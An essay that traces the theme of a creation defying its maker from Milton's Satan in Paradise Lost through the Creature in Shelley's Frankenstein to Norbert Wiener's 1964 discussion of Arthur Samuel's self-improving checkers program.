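# Milton's Satan as a model of the creation that defies its maker, from Paradise Lost to AI

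## Satan's case against his maker in Paradise Lost (1667)

John Milton's *Paradise Lost* (1667) is an English epic poem about Satan, an angel who revolts against God, and Adam and Eve, who disobey God by eating a forbidden fruit. People cite it in arguments about AI because Satan is a created mind of great ability who decides that he owes his maker nothing. In this comparison, the developer of an AI system corresponds to God. An artificial being reads the poem in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), and in 1964 the mathematician Norbert Wiener used it to ask whether a machine that learns could beat its inventor.

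The first edition had ten books and over ten thousand lines, as Fendesack notes in *John Milton*. Milton rearranged it into twelve books in 1674, and readers still cite the poem by that numbering, which Representative Poetry Online's *Paradise Lost* also uses.

### The story in order

Milton opens the poem in Hell, after the revolt has failed, but the earliest event in the story is the elevation of the Son. God summons all the angels, presents his only Son and appoints him their head. Every angel must kneel to the Son, and anyone who disobeys him disobeys God and falls into darkness with no hope of pardon. The angels sing and dance for the rest of the day, and all of them seem pleased. Satan, who is among the highest-ranking angels, lies awake. At midnight he wakes his second-in-command and has him pass on a false order that the legions must march north to prepare a reception for the Son.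 A third of the angels follow.

The war lasts three days. On the first, the archangel Michael cuts Satan with a sword and Satan feels pain for the first time, though the wound soon closes. The rebels invent cannon overnight and throw the loyal angels into some disorder, until the loyal angels tear up mountains and bury the guns under them. On the third day God sends the Son, who tells his troops to stand still and drives the rebels to the edge of Heaven by himself. The wall opens and the rebels leap out. They wake on a burning lake, and Satan decides it is "Better to reign in Hell than serve in Heav'n".

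Meanwhile, God makes a new world and a new kind of creature to live in it, and Satan sets out to ruin both. He enters a sleeping serpent, tells Eve that the fruit of the forbidden tree gave him speech and reason, and talks her into eating some. Adam knows better but eats anyway because he can't face losing her. They lose Paradise, and death comes into the world.

Most of what Satan says in Heaven is reported by Raphael, a loyal angel who tells the story to Adam as a warning. Raphael admits that he has to describe what spirits do in bodily terms so that a human can follow. The best of these speeches therefore come from an opponent, which makes their quality more striking.

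### Satan's argument

Satan's grievance comes before his theory. In *Book 5* (quoted from Standard Ebooks' modern-spelling text), Satan watches the Son receive his honours and "thought himself impaired". He keeps his command and title, but his standing has dropped relative to the Son's, and he takes that as an injury.

That night he already speaks in more general terms to his second-in-command. He says that God has imposed new laws, and that new laws may raise "new minds" in those who serve, who may then reconsider whether to serve.

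Satan makes the full case to his assembled legions. He addresses them by ranks such as Thrones, Dominations and Princedoms, and asks whether these titles still mean anything now that one newcomer has taken all the power. He complains that kneeling to God was already too much, and now they must kneel to God's image as well. Angels differ in rank, he argues, but they are all equally free, and rank is compatible with liberty. So nobody can reasonably claim to be king over beings who are his equals in freedom, even if they have less power and splendour, or impose laws on beings who do no wrong without them. He says the angels' own titles show that they exist "to govern, not to serve".

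Satan's argument has two weaknesses. He has to say that rank and liberty are compatible, because he is a commander talking to his own troops and an argument against all rank would lose him his army. But he then needs a reason why his rank is acceptable and the Son's isn't, and he never gives one. He also calls the angels "ordained" to govern, which means that someone must have ordained them.

One angel in the crowd, Abdiel, objects that Satan is disputing the terms of liberty with the being who made him what he is and set the limits of every angel's nature. He adds that the angels know from experience that God looks after their dignity, and that the Son's rule is more likely to raise them than to lower them, since as their head he now counts as one of them. Abdiel then grants, for the sake of argument, Satan's principle that it is unjust for an equal to reign over equals. He replies that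 Satan still isn't the Son's equal, nor are all the angels put together, because God made every one of them through the Son.

That last point is the most damaging to Satan's case, and his answer to it is the boldest thing he says. He asks who saw this creation happen and whether Abdiel remembers being made. "We know no time when we were not as now", he says, and he claims the angels are "self-begot, self-raised" by their own living power. Paul Cantor, in the lecture *Paradise Lost*, thinks Satan sounds like a Greek hero here, because he won't accept creation on hearsay, wants an eyewitness, and prefers to think of his own origin as a natural process. His demand for evidence is reasonable enough, but it doesn't prove that the angels made themselves, since a created being wouldn't remember a time before its creation either. His lack of memory is consistent with both accounts, and he chooses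 the one in which he owes nobody anything.

Abdiel replies that Satan will find out who created him when he finds out who can uncreate him. He offers no proof that God made Satan, and walks out alone through the jeering crowd.

Satan has also promised that a test of force will show who is whose equal. After the first day of fighting, he concludes that God must be "fallible" about the future, because the force God judged sufficient to subdue the rebels was not. The inference is fair, but the evidence is misleading, since Milton has already told the reader that God was limiting the strength of both armies and saving the victory for the Son.

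After his defeat, Milton's Satan changes his argument against God but does not drop it. In Hell, he concedes only that God is stronger, and claims that force has put God above beings whom reason made his equals. Much later, on his way to tempt Eve, he still doubts that God made the angels, adding "if they at least are his created" when he mentions them. Speaking as the serpent in Book IX, he passes this doubt on to Eve, telling her that the gods merely came first and use this advantage to make everyone believe that all things come from them.

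The best evidence of how much of this case Satan believes is his speech to the sun in Book IV of *Paradise Lost*, which he makes alone, with nobody to persuade. He admits that God "deserved no such return" from a being whom he had created in such brightness. He also admits that God's service wasn't hard and that God never reproached anyone for what he had given them. Satan couldn't stand the debt of endless gratitude, which he kept paying and still owed, and he thought that rising one step higher would clear it. He now sees that a grateful mind pays the debt simply by acknowledging it.

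Satan then looks for an excuse in his high rank, thinking that as a lesser angel he might have stayed happy and without ambition. But he sees that another great angel might have rebelled and drawn him in, and that other angels as great as he was did not fall. He admits that he had the same free will and the same power to stand. He considers asking for pardon but decides against it, partly from shame before the angels he misled. He also predicts that he would break his word. Back in his old position, he would soon unsay "what feigned submission swore", because in comfort he would take back vows he had made in pain. He concludes that God, who knows this too, won't offer a pardon, and that he won't ask for one.

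This confession comes before Satan's doubt in Book IX. When he is miserable, he seems to believe that God made him, but he seems to stop believing it when he has work to do.

Satan's conduct also undermines his talk of liberty. Cantor traces in him the familiar pattern of the rebel who becomes a tyrant. Satan seats himself on a mountain in imitation of God's, and by the end of the devils' council in Hell his followers are bowing to him as to a god. Abdiel had already told him on the battlefield that servitude means serving the unwise or a rebel, not someone worthier, and that Satan was a slave to himself.

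### God's defence and what it requires

In Book III God watches Satan flying towards the new world and tells the Son that mankind will fall through its own fault. He says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and made the angels the same way. If they had been unable to disobey, their obedience would have shown no loyalty or love, and he would have taken no pleasure in it. He foresaw the angels' revolt but denies that his foreknowledge influenced it. To prevent it, he would have had to change their nature and revoke the decree that made them free.

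Philosophers call this kind of argument a free-will defence: a good maker may create beings able to do wrong, because their freedom is worth the risk. The philosopher Tim Mulgan (2026), in *Why philosophers should read Paradise Lost*, compares Milton's version with the one that Alvin Plantinga published in 1974, and lists what any such defence has to assume:

1. Incompatibilism: if earlier events and the laws of nature determine what a creature does, the creature isn't free.
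2. Contra-divine freedom: not even God can decide what a creature will freely do. He can only create it and see.
3. Evil: creatures have this freedom when the choice is between good and evil.
4. Value: the freedom is good enough that God might choose it, despite the risk of actual evil.

The whole defence depends on contra-divine freedom, the unusual requirement that God cannot settle what his creatures freely choose. Without it, God could survey all the histories he might set going and pick one in which Satan freely kneels to the Son. Heaven would have just as much freedom and no war. If God passed up that option, he selected the revolt, and the answer to "whose but his own?" changes. Determinism would be one way for God to have this control, since he could fix every choice by fixing the starting conditions and the laws. Mulgan lists contra-divine freedom separately because God might be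 able to settle even undetermined choices.

Milton makes God's defence harder by having God announce the fall of man before it happens. Mulgan answers that God foresees what a creature will do only once that creature exists, and he accepts that the defence would fail if God knew beforehand. The defence therefore depends heavily on timing, and this answer looks more like Mulgan's repair than like anything God says in Book III.

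Adam and Eve's fall also brings disease and death to all their descendants, and to animals that would otherwise have lived in peace forever. Part of Mulgan's answer comes from Milton's unusual view of creation. Milton's God makes creatures out of his own substance, a kind of living matter, and Mulgan argues that anything made of it will have a freedom of its own. If so, God could not have made anyone, even an angel, without the risk of rebellion.

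Even if every premise holds, God's defence explains how Satan was able to disobey and why the blame is his, but it doesn't address Satan's question of what right God had to give the order.

### Who is right

Readers have long disagreed about whether to side with Satan. Orlando Reade's *Should You Sympathise With Satan?* (Darkness Visible, September 2026) points out that Satan sounds a little like Milton when he rails at the tyranny of Heaven, since Milton spent much of his adult life attacking tyrants. In the 1790s the poet William Blake wrote that Milton was on the devil's side "without knowing it", and other Romantics admired Satan too. Mulgan takes C. S. Lewis (1942) and William Empson (1961) as the two extremes of twentieth-century opinion. Lewis saw Satan as a ridiculous, cowardly fool in revolt against perfect goodness, while Empson saw him as a tragic hero fighting a doomed war against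 an authoritarian God.

Mulgan thinks that atheist and Christian readers both suffer from imaginative resistance, meaning a reader's refusal to imagine what an author asks for. Atheist readers can't see how any God could be good, so they can't imagine that Milton's is. Christian readers replace Milton's God with their own, so they can't imagine that Milton's God might not be good.

Mulgan starts from what God would have to be for the order to bind. On his reading, things are good to the extent that they resemble God, and creatures' duties come from what God actually commands. Authority over other creatures is a further gift, which God grants only among perfect creatures, only to someone better at deciding for the group, and only where the group lives better with somebody in charge. Ability alone doesn't confer it. Before the revolt Satan commanded his own legions but not every lesser angel,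 and angels have no authority in Paradise, though they outclass humans in almost everything. Satan couldn't accept that he held his rank on the same terms as the Son.

Mulgan argues that nothing explains why God chose this hierarchy over another. God could have commanded otherwise, and even God doesn't know why he chose as he did, because there is no explanation to know. This helps Satan's case more than it may seem to, since a different decree from the one that hurt him would have been equally just. Mulgan doesn't think this makes the decree tyrannical, because a perfectly good God would choose only among commands he could rightly give.

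Satan's case therefore depends on whether the being on the throne really is God, and Mulgan traces the fall to Satan's doubt about this. No perfect, rational creature would knowingly disobey a command it believed to be binding, so Satan must first have doubted the authority behind the command. He falls by refusing to believe that God is all-powerful and not just very powerful, that God made everything, including Satan, and that every value and rank depends on God.

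Mulgan admits that a perfect angel lacks the usual reasons to doubt any of this. Heaven has no rival religions and no evil yet to count against God's goodness, and God isn't hidden, since the angels meet him daily. But a finite mind can't fully understand an infinite one or have infallible knowledge of it. An angel trying to understand God has to weigh certainty against completeness, and simplicity against explanatory power, with no common scale for comparing them. Mulgan borrows from William James, who held that a person may believe beyond the evidence when the choice is live, momentous and forced and the intellect can't settle it. The elevation of the Son forces the choice, since each angel must either kneel or not.

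The loyal angels trust God without proof, and knowing him better confirms their trust. Satan refuses, and his refusal hardens as it becomes part of who he thinks he is. He tries one philosophy after another but never considers that the loyal angels might have been right.

Mulgan doesn't explain why Raphael stayed loyal and Satan didn't, though before the revolt they had the same evidence and the same perfection. An explanation would undermine his account. If some feature of Raphael's nature explained his loyalty, God could have given it to every angel, and contra-divine freedom would be gone. Mulgan says the choice belongs to the agent and isn't random, but he grants that philosophers dispute whether humans have any such power. Anyone who thinks an unexplained choice is just an accident will conclude that God left the outcome to luck.

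Milton's text also doesn't quite fit the idea that doubt came first. Raphael describes envy, then wounded pride, then malice, and Satan doesn't deny that he was created until Abdiel has used creation as an argument against him. In Book IV Satan blames pride and ambition and doesn't mention doubt. Mulgan could reply that if Satan feels "impaired" by God's decree, he already misunderstands who gave him his rank. In any case, Mulgan defends his interpretation only as worthwhile philosophy, not as a reading of Milton's text.

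Mulgan concedes that Satan might have a point in questioning God's authority over him if God weren't perfect, or hadn't created everything, or if his creatures didn't share his substance. In Mulgan's view, Satan's mistake is to treat God as just another person, and readers easily make it too. He writes that if you read the poem "without imagining God's meta-ethical transcendence" (God's place as the source of right and wrong), "you get *Frankenstein*".

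## The Creature reads Milton: Frankenstein (1818)

Mulgan's remark has some history behind it. When Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* (1818), English radicals had been taking Satan's side for a generation. In *The Marriage of Heaven and Hell* (early 1790s), Blake retold the war in Heaven as a conflict between Reason, which he identified with Milton's Messiah, and Desire, which he identified with Satan. He thought Milton "wrote in fetters" about God and the angels, and freely about devils, because he was a true poet and "of the Devil's party without knowing it." In *The Satanic Epic*, Forsyth (2003) accepts most of this but thinks Milton knew quite well what he was doing.

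William Godwin, an anarchist philosopher and Mary Shelley's father, made the political case for Satan in *Political Justice* (1793). In a passage Forsyth quotes, Godwin says Satan rebelled because he saw "no sufficient reason for that extreme inequality of rank and power". Godwin takes Satan at his word and ignores Satan's private admission that God's service wasn't hard. Godwin is a likelier influence on *Frankenstein* than Blake, since Mary Shelley grew up with her father's ideas and dedicated the novel to him.

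Mary Shelley's husband, the poet Percy Shelley, wrote the best-known praise of Milton's Satan too late for it to be a source for *Frankenstein*. He admired Satan's "energy and magnificence" in *A Defence of Poetry*. Romantic Circles, a scholarly website with an annotated text of the novel, dates that essay to 1821, five years after she began writing, and adds that she may have influenced him. In *On The Devil, and Devils*, which scholars usually date to about 1820, he complains that God made mankind under the same "conditions of imperfection" as the rebel angels, and again foresaw that it would end badly.

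Mary Shelley certainly knew *Paradise Lost*. According to Mandy Green's *‘Two Great Sexes Animate the World’*, Percy gave her a copy in June 1815 and read it aloud to her in the evenings while she was writing *Frankenstein*.

### An education in a hovel

Victor Frankenstein, a student at Ingolstadt, discovers how to give life to dead matter and builds an enormous man. In his early excitement, he expects a whole new species to be grateful to him: "No father could claim the gratitude of his child so completely". But when the Creature comes to life, Victor can't bear the sight of him. He runs downstairs when the Creature stretches out a hand, and he never gives the Creature a name.

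The Creature takes shelter in a hovel beside a cottage, where he secretly watches the De Laceys, an exiled French family, and does small favors for them. He learns French by listening while the son, Felix, teaches it to a foreign guest. Then he finds a bag containing three books: Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, a volume of Plutarch's *Lives* and *Paradise Lost*.

The Creature learns gloom from Werther, who kills himself. Plutarch's statesmen raise his spirits, and he prefers the peaceable lawgivers to the warriors. He attributes this preference to the gentle family he has been watching, and thinks he might have felt differently if a young soldier "burning for glory and slaughter" had introduced him to humanity.

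The Creature reads *Paradise Lost*, like the other books he has found, as "a true history", so he takes God's care for Adam as fact and compares it with his own case. Like Adam, he has no link to any other being. But Adam came from God's hands happy and perfect and could talk with angels, while the Creature is "wretched, helpless, and alone". He decides that Satan is "the fitter emblem of my condition". At first he makes this comparison because of envy, not rebellion. He feels envy when he watches the cottagers' happiness, as Satan did when he saw the happiness of others.

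The Creature can also now read the papers he found in clothes taken from Victor's laboratory. They are Victor's journal of the four months before the Creature's creation, and they include a disgusted description of his body. With this record, he can't deny that someone made him, as Milton's Satan could. Leslie Tannenbaum (1977), in *From Filthy Type to Truth*, points out that even Milton's Adam can't describe his own origin, so the Creature has a privilege that Adam lacked, but it sickens him. He complains that God made man beautiful in his own image, while the Creature's body is a "filthy type" of Victor's. He adds that even Satan had fellow devils for company, whereas he is alone.

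Unlike Satan, who complained that his maker asked too much of him, the Creature has a maker who has asked nothing of him and given him nothing. The Creature knows what he is missing because he has read about Milton's God.

The Creature stays hopeful for months. He approaches the family's blind father while the old man is alone, and the father is kind to him until the others come home and Felix beats him with a stick. The Creature could tear Felix apart, but he holds back. That night he declares war on mankind. The next day he decides that he was too hasty and plans to try again, but the family flees and he burns down the cottage.

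The Creature sets out for Geneva to find Victor. On the way he pulls a drowning girl from a river, and a man shoots him for it. Near Geneva he meets a small boy and thinks of bringing him up as a friend, since a child might not yet have learned to hate ugliness. The boy screams and says his father is M. Frankenstein. The Creature tells the boy he will be his first victim, and strangles him. Then he takes a portrait the boy was wearing and hides it in the dress of Justine Moritz, who had nursed the child. The court has her executed for the murder.

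### "I ought to be thy Adam"

Victor meets the Creature on a glacier near Chamonix and tries to kill him. The Creature dodges and offers terms: "Do your duty towards me, and I will do mine". He promises to be "mild and docile" to Victor, his "natural lord and king", if Victor does his part. Then he says, "I ought to be thy Adam; but I am rather the fallen angel", and complains that Victor drives him from joy "for no misdeed".

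By now he has caused two deaths, so the complaint makes sense only if he means the night Victor left him, before he had done anything. It is also an odd thing to say about Satan, since, as Romantic Circles notes, most readers of Milton wouldn't accept a Satan more sinned against than sinning. The Creature has combined Adam's innocence with Satan's punishment. But the speech has some effect on Victor, who feels for the first time "what the duties of a creator towards his creature were".

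Mary Shelley's epigraph is a related complaint from Book X of *Paradise Lost*, where Adam, after his fall, asks God: "Did I request thee, Maker, from my clay / To mould me man?" Green notes that it appears on the title page of all three volumes of the 1818 edition. Adam soon takes the complaint back, reasoning that he enjoyed the good things in his life before he objected to the terms, and that he wouldn't accept the same excuse from a disobedient son. Tannenbaum calls the question a cavil in Milton but a just defence in the novel, because the Creature never had the good things Adam enjoyed.

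The 1831 edition omits the epigraph. According to the notes to the University of Virginia's online text of *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus*, Victor's own pride is to blame in the 1818 edition, whereas in 1831 he is more at the mercy of fate. The case against the maker is therefore stronger in the first edition.

Victor also uses the poem to describe himself. Near death on the ship of Robert Walton, the Arctic explorer who writes the story down, he says that "like the archangel who aspired to omnipotence, I am chained in an eternal hell". Victor and the Creature now both compare themselves to Satan, Victor because of his ambition and the Creature because of his exclusion. Tannenbaum thinks Victor comes off worse than Milton's Satan, who meets his own monstrous offspring, Death, and ends up acknowledging him, whereas Victor runs from his. Victor also never explains to the Creature why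 he botched and abandoned him, which leaves the Creature to do all the justifying.

Victor lacks the perfection on which Mulgan rests God's authority. He is a frightened student, and any claim he has to obedience or gratitude must come from what he does for the Creature. Mary Shelley's mother, Mary Wollstonecraft, had similarly argued in *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* that parents have a strong claim on their children's gratitude if they "discharge their duty". Green notes that Mary Shelley was reading that book in December 1816, while she was writing the novel.

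### The mate

The Creature remembers that Milton's Adam asked his maker for a companion, and he demands a female of his own kind from Victor as a right. He promises to take her to the wilds of South America and live on acorns and berries. He argues, "My vices are the children of a forced solitude that I abhor". Victor objects that the Creature will miss human company and come back with an accomplice, and that the promise may be a trick. The Creature swears an oath by the sun and the sky. Victor agrees, partly because he thinks justice requires it and partly because he doubts he could resist such a strong being.

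Later, on a remote Scottish island, with the second body well advanced, Victor reconsiders. The female creature might be far worse than her mate. They might hate each other, or she might leave him and make him angrier still. If they got on, they might have children, whose descendants could threaten the human species. The Creature has sworn to keep away from people, but she hasn't, and she might reject "a compact made before her creation".

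This last worry is Adam's complaint seen from the maker's side. A promise made before someone exists can't count as that person's promise. Victor sees this about the second creature, but he expected gratitude from the first, who had never agreed to give it.

Liberties' *Monster of the Enlightenment* (2026) defends Victor's refusal to make the Creature a mate as a brave attempt to take responsibility. Victor failed to predict what would become of his first creation, so he has little reason to trust his hopes for another. Tannenbaum disagrees, and thinks making the mate would have done the most to repair Victor's earlier wrong. In Tannenbaum's view, Victor refuses because he won't believe that the Creature can give or receive love.

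Victor's doubts about the bargain seem reasonable. The people at risk had no say in it, the damage might be permanent, and the promise came from someone who had killed a child and framed an innocent woman. Milton's Satan gives another reason for doubt, since he expected to break any vow he made in pain.

The way Victor refuses is much harder to defend. He looks up, sees the Creature grinning at the window, and tears the unfinished body apart in front of him. He has no plan for what the Creature will do next, and he later says, "I did not reflect that a voluntary act of mine could avert it". He also doesn't consider a safer version of the bargain, such as making the companion unable to have children, though he was building her body himself. And he could have tried being kind to the Creature, who had told him that he would make peace with all mankind for the sake of one being who was kind to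 him.

The Creature confronts Victor that night. On the glacier he had called Victor his lord and king, but now he calls him a slave and tells him, "You are my creator, but I am your master;—obey!" Unlike Milton's God, who always remains stronger than Satan, Victor has made someone taller, faster and stronger than himself. Even so, Victor refuses to go back to work, and the Creature can only punish him, not force him. He kills Victor's friend Clerval and then, on Victor's wedding night, his bride Elizabeth.

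### Whether neglect explains the murders

"I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend", the Creature tells Victor. He blames his misery on abandonment and rejection, and says that happiness would make him good again. His defiance follows from neglect, whereas Satan revolts while he is still one of the most favoured beings in Heaven.

Wollstonecraft had explained political violence in a similar way. According to Liberties, she rejected the idea that people are naturally inclined to evil and blamed the cruelty of the French Revolution on the oppression that came before it.

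There is good evidence that the Creature started out kind. He helps the cottagers for months without reward, doesn't hit back when Felix beats him, and saves a girl from drowning even after declaring war on humanity. We have only his word for most of this. He tells it to Victor while trying to win him over, and Victor repeats it to Walton. But Victor believes much of it despite having strong reason to doubt him.

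It is less clear that Victor's neglect led to the murders. Felix and the man who shot the Creature also rejected him, and if the De Laceys had taken him in, he might have been harmless in spite of Victor. The Creature answers that only Victor owes him anything. That is a reasonable argument for blaming Victor, but it still leaves his neglect as only one cause among several.

Neglect can explain the Creature's rage, but it is a weaker explanation for his choice of victims. William insults him and struggles, but the Creature decides to kill the boy on hearing the name Frankenstein. Justine hasn't seen him at all. He frames her because he assumes she would smile at anyone but him, and he credits Felix's lessons and the harsh laws of man with teaching him how. He had to think in order to frame her, and he could have walked away.

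Nobody finds out whether happiness would have made him good again, because Victor destroys the mate before anyone can.

The Creature can't settle how much of the evil he did was his own choice. In his last speech, to Walton, he says he was "the slave, not the master of an impulse" that he hated. Moments later he says "Evil thenceforth became my good", an echo of Satan's decision in Book IV, and describes evil as an element he had "willingly chosen". He asks why nobody hates Felix or the man who shot him, then admits that he has strangled the innocent in their sleep. Unlike Satan, the Creature asks his maker for pardon, but Victor is already dead. He leaves for the far north to burn himself, so that nobody can use his remains to make another like him.

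The novel makes it believable that neglect can turn a kind being against its maker, but that doesn't mean good care would have kept the Creature loyal. Milton's Satan and Adam both had an attentive maker, and both disobeyed him.

### What Milton does to the Creature

Sandra Gilbert and Susan Gubar, in *The Madwoman in the Attic* (1979), read the novel as a retelling of Milton's story about women, in which to be female is to be fallen. They wrote that "the part of Eve is all the parts" and identified her especially with the Creature. The novel mentions Eve explicitly only once, when the Creature complains that "no Eve soothed my sorrows", though Green, who quotes Gilbert and Gubar, says it never does. The Creature thinks of Eve as the companion he lacks and never compares himself to her. Yet his first sight of his reflection in a pool parodies hers, as Tannenbaum observes. This gives Gilbert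 and Gubar some support, since he seems to resemble Eve without noticing.

John B. Lamb, in *Mary Shelley's Frankenstein and Milton's Monstrous Myth* (1992), objected to the "monologic and monolithic voice" of *Paradise Lost*. Green cites him for the view that Mary Shelley was deliberately criticising that voice. Zaven Paré, in *Frankenstein’s lectures*, is similarly suspicious of everything the Creature reads, arguing that the books trap him in human values that lead him to see himself as a monster.

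Lauren Shohet takes a kinder view of Milton's influence on the novel. The Villanova English department's *Dr. Lauren Shohet publishes article on Milton and Frankenstein* (2018) summarises her argument that the main characters are different kinds of reader: the Creature knows Milton's work, Walton is oblivious to it, and Victor is aware of it but carefully avoids it. She finds the novel surprisingly sympathetic to parts of Milton's religious outlook. Green also thinks better of the poem, calling it a kind of surrogate parent that makes the Creature's loneliness worse but helps him understand himself and suggests a companion as the remedy.

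The Creature's account fits Shohet and Green better than Paré. He borrows Satan's language after Felix beats him, when he says he bore "a hell within me". But he had known the poem for months by then and was still hopeful until the beating changed him. He also keeps noticing where the poem doesn't match his life, since he has neither Adam's protector nor Satan's friends. The one idea he takes from Milton and never questions is that a maker should look after what he makes, and even Victor agrees for a while.

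## Wiener's game between creator and creature (1964)

Victor Frankenstein built someone stronger than himself and learned too late that he couldn't control him. Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought engineers might soon face a similar problem with machines that learn. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living beings, and after the Second World War he refused to do any more military work. *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book from the last year of his life, discusses three subjects he thought bore on religion: machines that learn, machines that copy themselves, and the division of work between people and machines. Wiener brings up *Paradise Lost* when he discusses machines that learn.

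William Rapaport's course page *Frankenstein's Monster vs. Norbert Wiener* prints Wiener's defence of "heretical and forbidden opinions" next to Victor Frankenstein's account of his ambition. The pairing is a little unfair to Wiener, who spends part of his 1964 book attacking people he calls gadget worshipers. They admire machines partly because a machine never talks back and needs no personal consideration. Victor wanted something closer to that.

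### The Devil's game with God

In his second chapter, Wiener argues that *Paradise Lost* and the biblical Book of Job have the same theme. In both, the Devil plays a game with God, for the souls of mankind in *Paradise Lost* and for Job's soul in the Book of Job. Both games set a maker against something he made, because orthodox Jewish and Christian doctrine holds that God created the Devil. Otherwise, there would be two independent powers in the universe, one good and one evil.

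Wiener thinks this leaves two possibilities. If God is all-powerful and all-knowing, only a fool would play against him, and the Devil is supposed to be clever. But if God has to bombard the rebels with thunderbolts, he has only "a very great strength", and Satan might have won the war in Heaven and taken the throne. A real contest therefore requires a God who is less than omnipotent and "may very well lose the game". Milton's Satan reaches much the same conclusion about God after the first day of fighting.

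This argument treats two contests as one: the war for the throne and the contest over mankind. In the war, Milton's God limits both armies and could end the fighting whenever he likes, so the thunderbolts don't show that he needed them. Strength doesn't settle the contest over mankind. If the free-will defence works, even an omnipotent God can't decide what Adam and Eve will freely do, so he could lose their loyalty without being weak. Wiener doesn't consider this possibility.

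It probably wouldn't have troubled Wiener much. He says early in the book that words like "omnipotence" are loose, reverent ways of describing very great power, and that he wants to compare religious stories with more limited cases. His main question is whether any maker, even a limited one, can "play a significant game with his own creature". The difficulty is that the creature seems to get all its abilities from the maker, so it has nothing of its own to win with.

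### A machine that beat its inventor

Wiener answers yes, citing a checkers program that IBM researcher Arthur Samuel wrote in the 1950s. Checkers was a good test because nobody knew how to play it perfectly. Anyone can learn the best reply to every move in tic-tac-toe, which makes the game dull, and Wiener says an omniscient God would find checkers just as trivial. But Burck (1964), in the *Fortune* feature *Will the computer outwit man?*, puts the number of possible choices in a game of checkers at 10⁴⁰. Neither a person nor a computer could go through them all, so both have to use rules of thumb.

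In Wiener's simplified account, the machine finds the moves that the rules allow. It rates each one on features that matter to good players, such as how many squares a player commands, how freely the player's pieces can move and how many pieces the player has. It multiplies each rating by a weight for the feature's importance and adds up the results to get the move's figure of merit. Then it plays the move with the highest figure.

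If the weights never change, an opponent who finds a trick that works can use it forever. A learning machine also keeps a record of past games and uses the results to revise its weights. It raises the figure of merit for positions that occur mostly in games it won and lowers it for those that occur mostly in games it lost. Wiener gives two possible sets of weights for command, mobility and number of pieces, 9:4:4 and 10:3:2. The table applies both sets to two hypothetical moves.

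| | Command | Mobility | Pieces | Figure of merit at 9:4:4 | Figure of merit at 10:3:2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 2 | 5 | 1 | 18 + 20 + 4 = 42 | 20 + 15 + 2 = 37 |
| Move B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 27 + 8 + 4 = 39 | 30 + 6 + 2 = 38 |

With weights of 9:4:4, A's three extra points of mobility are worth 12 and B's extra point of command is worth 9, so the machine plays A. With weights of 10:3:2, the same advantages are worth 9 and 10, so it plays B. The move changes even though the board position is the same and no one has instructed the machine to switch, which leaves an opponent who was counting on A in trouble.

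The real program was more complicated. Samuel explains in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that it usually looked at least three moves ahead, assumed that its opponent would pick the replies worst for the program, and scored the resulting positions. It also revised its weights during a game, not afterwards, as Wiener describes. After each move, it compared its earlier score for a position with a new score based on looking further ahead. If the new score was higher, the program had probably undervalued its position, so it gave more weight to the features that had counted in its favour.

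Samuel had this version, called Alpha, practise against Beta, a version that kept the same weights throughout a game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. When Alpha had lost several times, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get it out of a rut. Alpha played badly for its first 14 games. After about 20, some fairly good amateurs called it "tricky but beatable", and by the 28th it seemed to be approaching better-than-average play. Samuel concluded that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours, to play better than the person who programmed it.

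Wiener reports that after a day or so of practice the machine beat Samuel fairly consistently for a considerable period. He adds that Samuel was no expert at checkers and could win again after some instruction and practice. But in October 1964 Burck wrote that the program "now consistently beats him". Samuel had kept working on the program, so both accounts may have been right when written.

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel says that his checkers program had improved greatly but still couldn't outplay the masters. In a later draft, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he admits that even weaker players had found its limitations and could lead it into lines of play where it did very badly. Learning had evidently not removed the rigidity that Wiener saw in machines with fixed weights.

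Checkers later became the first non-trivial game to be completely solved, according to Rare Pike's *Checkers and Computers*, so a program can now play it much as Wiener's God would. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016.

### What Samuel put in

Wiener had already used checkers programs as a warning in his 1960 *Science* article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, which he thought made them wrongly confident that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. The checkers programs, he wrote, "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

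Samuel objected in the same journal four months later. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he says a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and gives back only what people have put into it, apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them under the programmer's rules. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new* quotes a version in which he names Wiener as his target. The article adds that the press was treating Wiener as a better-educated Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who had predicted that machines might take control of mankind.

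In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener grants that, in one sense, the designer builds in all of the machine's unexpected intelligence. But the designer needn't have foreseen the habits the machine develops. If Samuel had foreseen them all, Wiener argues, he should have been able to beat his own program easily.

That last step doesn't follow, because you can understand exactly how an opponent plays and still lose because it calculates faster than you do. This is how Samuel explained his defeats to Burck. Samuel's own paper has better evidence for Wiener's point. Samuel supplied a list of features but started the program with equal weights because he didn't know the right weights, and he clearly hadn't planned all the changes that followed. Over the first 28 games, at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point. Two of them came back to the top with their signs reversed, so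 the program had begun to treat an advantage as a drawback, or the other way round.

So a maker can build in everything a machine needs and still be surprised by it, and lose to it. But this doesn't give the machine a will. Samuel didn't let the program revise the rule that having more pieces than its opponent is good, because this rule helped define its task. If he had reversed it, he says, the program would have played "give-away" checkers and learned to get better at losing its pieces. Only the experimenter could make that change, whereas Milton's Satan makes a similar change himself when he decides that evil will be his good.

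When the program beat Samuel, it was doing what he had built it to do, so it outplayed him without defying him. A creation outplays its maker when it does better than he does in a contest he has set up, and defies him when it refuses his orders or pursues an aim he has forbidden. Satan defies God but can't beat him. Samuel lost to his program but could still stop it whenever he liked and return it by hand to an earlier state. Victor is worse off than God or Samuel, because the Creature both overpowers and defies him.

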